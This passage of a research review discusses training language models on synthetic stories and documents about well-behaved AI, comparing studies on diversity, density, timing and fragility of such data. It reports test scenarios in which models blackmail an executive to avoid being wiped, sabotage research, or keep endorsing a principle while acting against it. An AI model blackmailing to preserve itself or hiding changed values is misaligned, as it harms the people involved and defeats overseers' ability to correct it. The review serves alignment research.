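*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* comes closest to testing variety directly. The researchers had GPT-4o imitate stories from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories written by people. A program drew the topic for each imitation from a list, and the researchers made seven versions of the dataset by lengthening the list from 20 topics to 10,000. Each version had 30,000 stories, or about 1,500 per topic in the 20-topic version and three per topic in the 10,000-topic version. The researchers then trained three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, to write the fifth sentence of a story from the first four, and tested how well the models predicted the last sentences of new human-written stories.

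Models made better predictions when the generated stories they were trained on covered more topics. Models trained on human stories did better still, even when the generated stories were more varied by distinct-5. The researchers attribute this to a distribution shift, a systematic difference between GPT-4o's stories and human ones. That may explain the advantage of human stories, but it doesn't explain the differences among the generated sets, because the sets with more topics worked better despite being generally farther from human writing (3.02 for the longest list against 2.45 for the shortest, where 0 means no difference). Part of the shift may also be trivial, since GPT-4o's last sentences differed in length from the human ones.

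Replacing a tenth of a human-written training set with generated stories made the model's predictions worse, and each larger share made them worse still. Adding generated stories to a set of only 2,000 human-written ones also made predictions worse.

The results were more favourable for a second task, answering questions about long narratives. GPT-4o's questions and answers stayed close to the human ones, and adding them to a small human set generally improved the models. Less varied questions often helped more, particularly with the 1-billion-parameter model, and in a separate comparison the smallest model did worse as its questions became more varied. The paper's general warning against highly diverse data seems to come more from these results than from the results for stories.

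A developer of moral fiction can learn only a little from this experiment. It suggests that GPT-4o's endings are a poor guide to human ones, since the last sentence of a story often contains its outcome. But the researchers varied only the topics, and a longer list of topics may not change a generator's usual verdicts. Predicting human stories is also the wrong test for a developer who wants an AI to behave better than the AIs in human science fiction.

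### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues test behaviour directly with a blackmail scenario, in which a model reads company emails showing that Kyle, an executive, is about to have the model wiped and is having an affair. They suspect that a model without enough relevant safety training treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction usually would. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, new stories could change how the model predicts an AI character will act.

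Their first experiment used 14 million tokens of fiction written by a base model. The prompt contained Anthropic's constitution and said that Claude, having understood it deeply, had written the following story about superintelligent AI. Only the title and length varied between prompts, so any other variety had to come from the base model, though base models do write more varied stories than assistants. The researchers trained one model on these stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although none was specifically about blackmail.

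A later set of about 12,000 stories, each about 2,500 tokens long, showed an AI with good mental health. It sets boundaries, keeps its self-criticism in check and stays calm in difficult conversations, many of them quite ordinary. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts and emotions, emphasising how it ought to experience the situation. Adding these stories to the team's other documents reduced blackmail and related misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large corpus that combined documents about the constitution with many positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

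The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories make them work. They believe the psychological content matters, but concede that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Some of the gain may also come from the amount of text added. The new stories added 30 million tokens, and in other runs the blackmail rate kept falling as the corpus grew, up to 350 million tokens.

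They are more confident that diverse data is crucial, but their clearest experiment on this used reinforcement learning. When they kept the same user requests but gave the model more varied instructions and descriptions of tools it didn't need, misbehaviour fell somewhat faster. No experiment compared varied stories with repetitive ones.

In their drafting instructions, they told the generator to vary the tone and to make some documents neutral about the constitution or even critical of it. But any quotation from Claude must agree completely with the constitution. The documents can therefore vary in their opinions of the AI but not in how it behaves.

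### Dense documents and long stories

Tice and colleagues got a larger effect with much less fiction. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. Training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. The share fell from 40 to 6 per cent on scenarios that were based on a textbook and had no matching documents in the training data. After both models had the same post-training and were prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on these documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

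All the events in these documents are invented, but only some of the documents are written as fiction. They include research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. Six models wrote about 2,800 documents for each scenario. The corpus was therefore extremely repetitive in its situations but fairly varied in form, which may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether repetition helps.

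Tice and colleagues also tried two all-fiction mixtures. One contained rewritten classics, including the *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other contained stories from the angel project, with a special symbol in place of the angels' name. Both did much worse than the dense documents.

| | Mental health stories | Angel stories | Rewritten classics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 12,000 | 28,872 | 5,219 |
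| Average length in tokens | 2,500 | 12,000 | 169,000 |
| Role of the AI or angel | Central, with its thoughts narrated | Often not the main character | Often not the main character |
| Trained model | A Claude model | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Test | Mostly acting as an agent | Choosing between two actions | Choosing between two actions |
| Result | 1.3 to 3 times less misbehaviour | Worse than dense documents | Worse than dense documents |

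The angel stories did better when the prompt told the model trained on them that it was one of the beings in the stories. That model then made bad choices less often than the ordinary model, a result the angel project's team called mildly positive. But the comparison overstates the stories' effect, because Tice and colleagues had also removed most text about AI from the rest of the training data of the model given the stories. In another model, removing such text had by itself reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent.

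They offer several explanations for why the fiction failed. The dense documents resemble the test questions, and a small model may not be able to apply lessons from everyday plots to a crisis. Most of the tokens in long stories also describe scenery, plot and other people. This last explanation fits the success of the mental health stories, which are short and focus on the AI's thoughts, but the two teams' models and tests differ so much that the comparison is inconclusive.

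If density is what matters, richer fiction is at a disadvantage. In the night nurse story, the woman in the corridor and the sister in Hull make Emily's lie harder to judge, but they also take up tokens that could have gone to Sarah's decision. Nobody has tested whether including them helps the model more than writing more about that decision would. Tice and colleagues changed length, subject and characters together, so their results can't isolate the effect of variety.

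### What later training leaves in place

Later training can also weaken a story's influence. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the result with a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In tests where they worked as agents, their average scores were about the same.

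In chat tests, the model generally behaved at least as well as the untouched copy after training on either kind of document. Documents about good AI reduced blackmail more, while those about bad AI helped more on a set of prompts with difficult trade-offs, long-term consequences or morally ambiguous situations. OpenAI has no good explanation for this. One guess is that reading about failures makes them easier for the model to recognise, which helps it learn good behaviour faster later.

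That would be an argument for stories in which characters behave badly, but the timing seems to matter. When Tice and colleagues spread documents about misbehaving AI throughout training, the model chose badly less often after post-training than the ordinary model did (21 per cent of the time against 34). When they added them only near the end of base training, the model chose badly about 42 per cent of the time.

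Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effect of such documents can be fragile. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 assignments in which both principles required the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the training assignments instead favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the figure was 13 per cent. This second model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

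A few later examples with a different lesson might therefore cancel the effect of a large collection of moral stories, and asking the model about its values might not reveal the change. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefit of their documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, though this later training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

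### Patterns that become habits

In a research update from June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes teaching Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is vague. Each training example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the team, a model that sees only situations in which a trait is appropriate can reduce its loss by always showing the trait.

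The team now has a model read batches of training examples and list recurring patterns. A program merges the lists, and a second check counts how often each pattern occurs in a larger sample. Using this method, the team found that many answers in the training data opened by validating the user's emotions. When they removed those examples and retrained, such openings fell from 26 to 20 per cent of the model's answers. The model's score on a test of whether it would endorse a user's delusions barely changed, so a behavioural test alone would not have revealed the habit.

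These examples were chats, but the team found a similar problem in its longer documents. Again and again, a character criticised something Gemini had done, then realised that it had been right. The researchers think this made the training signal less clear, though they didn't test it separately. The plot resembles the one in which Emily objects to Sarah's report and later comes to understand. A model trained on ten thousand such stories could learn that critics always change their minds, which is a poor lesson for an assistant that people need to correct. Hidden themes, such as the allegories about chatbots that Gwern sees in the contest stories, could spread in the same way.

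Training on examples of good behaviour can also make a model behave badly in other settings. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports training models only on examples that were right in their original setting, then testing them where the same behaviour was wrong. In the tests on gender equality, the share of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to 29–51 per cent. The training examples weren't stories either, but a collection of stories in which honesty always means reporting a colleague may carry the same risk. Including a few stories in which reporting is a mistake might reduce it.

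The story form may strengthen such lessons. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and Venkatesh (2026) taught a model false facts. When a fact was part of a coherent story, the model believed it more deeply and became less misaligned than when it had instructions to assert the fact. If a hostel place turns up in every nurse story, a model might absorb the false fact that someone can always find another bed and advise people accordingly, though nobody has tested this.

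### Stated reasons and open verdicts

The argument for spelling out a character's motive is that an action alone doesn't reveal it. Baines and colleagues trained another model on documents about clerks who maximise profit, then on the same 8,192 assignments as the charter model. It chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time when the principles conflicted. The two models learned opposite lessons from the same assignments because their earlier training documents described different motives. A thousand stories in which Sarah silently reports a false chart would likewise fit a nurse who cares about patients, one who fears the supervisor and one who wants Emily's job.

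Kutasov and colleagues have similar evidence from chats. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an AI could misbehave but doesn't. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

The argument against explicit lessons is that they are among the clearest signs of flat fiction. A model trained on them may moralise in its own stories, or repeat the principle without acting on it. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. Google DeepMind's team found that its models could state the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

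The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a story can be unclear about its facts, its motives or its verdict.

| What is unclear | In the night nurse story | Possible effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nobody learns whether the false reading harmed the old man | Practice in judging a choice without knowing how it turned out |
| Motives | Sarah may want to protect patients or to get Emily's job | It may learn either motive |
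| Verdict | Everything is known, and readers still disagree about Sarah | It may learn to weigh both sides, or that anything can be defended |

The evidence for stated reasons is mainly evidence against unclear motives. It gives no reason for the narrator to announce who was right. Consider this version of the ending:

> A wrong chart will hurt someone when I'm not there to see it, Sarah thought, but I'll see him on the street by Friday. She rang the supervisor.

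Sarah's reasons are clear, and a reader can still think she should have put the phone down. Adding "It was the right thing to do" would judge her action for the reader without explaining any more about why she acted. The narrator doesn't have to state the reasons. Google DeepMind's team had documents convey them through a quotation from the AI, an observer's inference or the consequences of the action.

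Stories should settle some moral questions. One meant to discourage blackmail, for example, shouldn't leave readers wondering whether an AI was right to blackmail Kyle. But the AI can still have doubts. Kutasov and colleagues' most effective instructions for producing their answers told the model to admit uncertainty about the right course, argue openly against rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people. A story could similarly leave readers divided over a rule that the AI objects to but doesn't break.

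The narrator of the mental health stories both gives the AI's reasons and implies how it ought to feel, so the stories can't show which of the two matters. A developer could separate them by training models on four versions of the same stories, one for each combination of stating or omitting the character's reasons and including or omitting the narrator's approval. All four should have the same events and about the same length. If stating reasons helps and approval adds nothing, developers could drop the morals from their stories without making the trained model behave worse.

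### Learning from people's disagreements

Stories might help a model behave well under temptation, and ambiguous ones might also teach it to recognise when people disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to teach this with real cases. It used two sets of human judgements. One contains 32,000 personal accounts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with other users' votes. The other contains 10,000 pairs of actions, with crowdworkers' opinions on which is less ethical.

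The aim was calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match the split among people. If 80 per cent of people think the second action is worse, the model should give that answer a probability of 80 per cent. The untrained models could be far off. One pair of actions was posting amateur work on a piano forum and being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting you about where you are. Four in five people thought the anger was worse, but the model Zephyr gave the piano post a 98 per cent probability of being worse.

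Fine-tuning three small models improved one measure of calibration by 24 to 32 per cent on the personal accounts. On the pairs, it improved by 29 per cent for two of the models and 5 per cent for the third. The results were weaker on the other measure, cross-entropy, where lower is better and a model that always answered fifty-fifty would score about 0.69. On the pairs, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.74 before training and between 0.68 and 0.70 after it, so they had mostly learned not to be confidently wrong. On the personal accounts they did better, scoring between 0.60 and 0.67.

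This is old evidence from small models, and the researchers acknowledge that reducing every case to right or wrong loses much of the ambiguity. An important difference from ordinary story training is that these models also trained on people's verdicts about the cases. A nurse story shows the model that Sarah rings the supervisor, but not that half the readers thought she shouldn't have. An open ending may not be enough to teach the model that people disagree.

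If a developer has already collected readers' verdicts to select the stories, some training examples could follow the story with a discussion in which readers give their judgements and reasons, in the same proportions as the collected verdicts. Comparing a model trained on these examples with one trained on the stories alone would show whether the disagreement has to be spelled out. The discussion would state moral views explicitly, but they would come from several people who disagree, and the story itself could leave them out.
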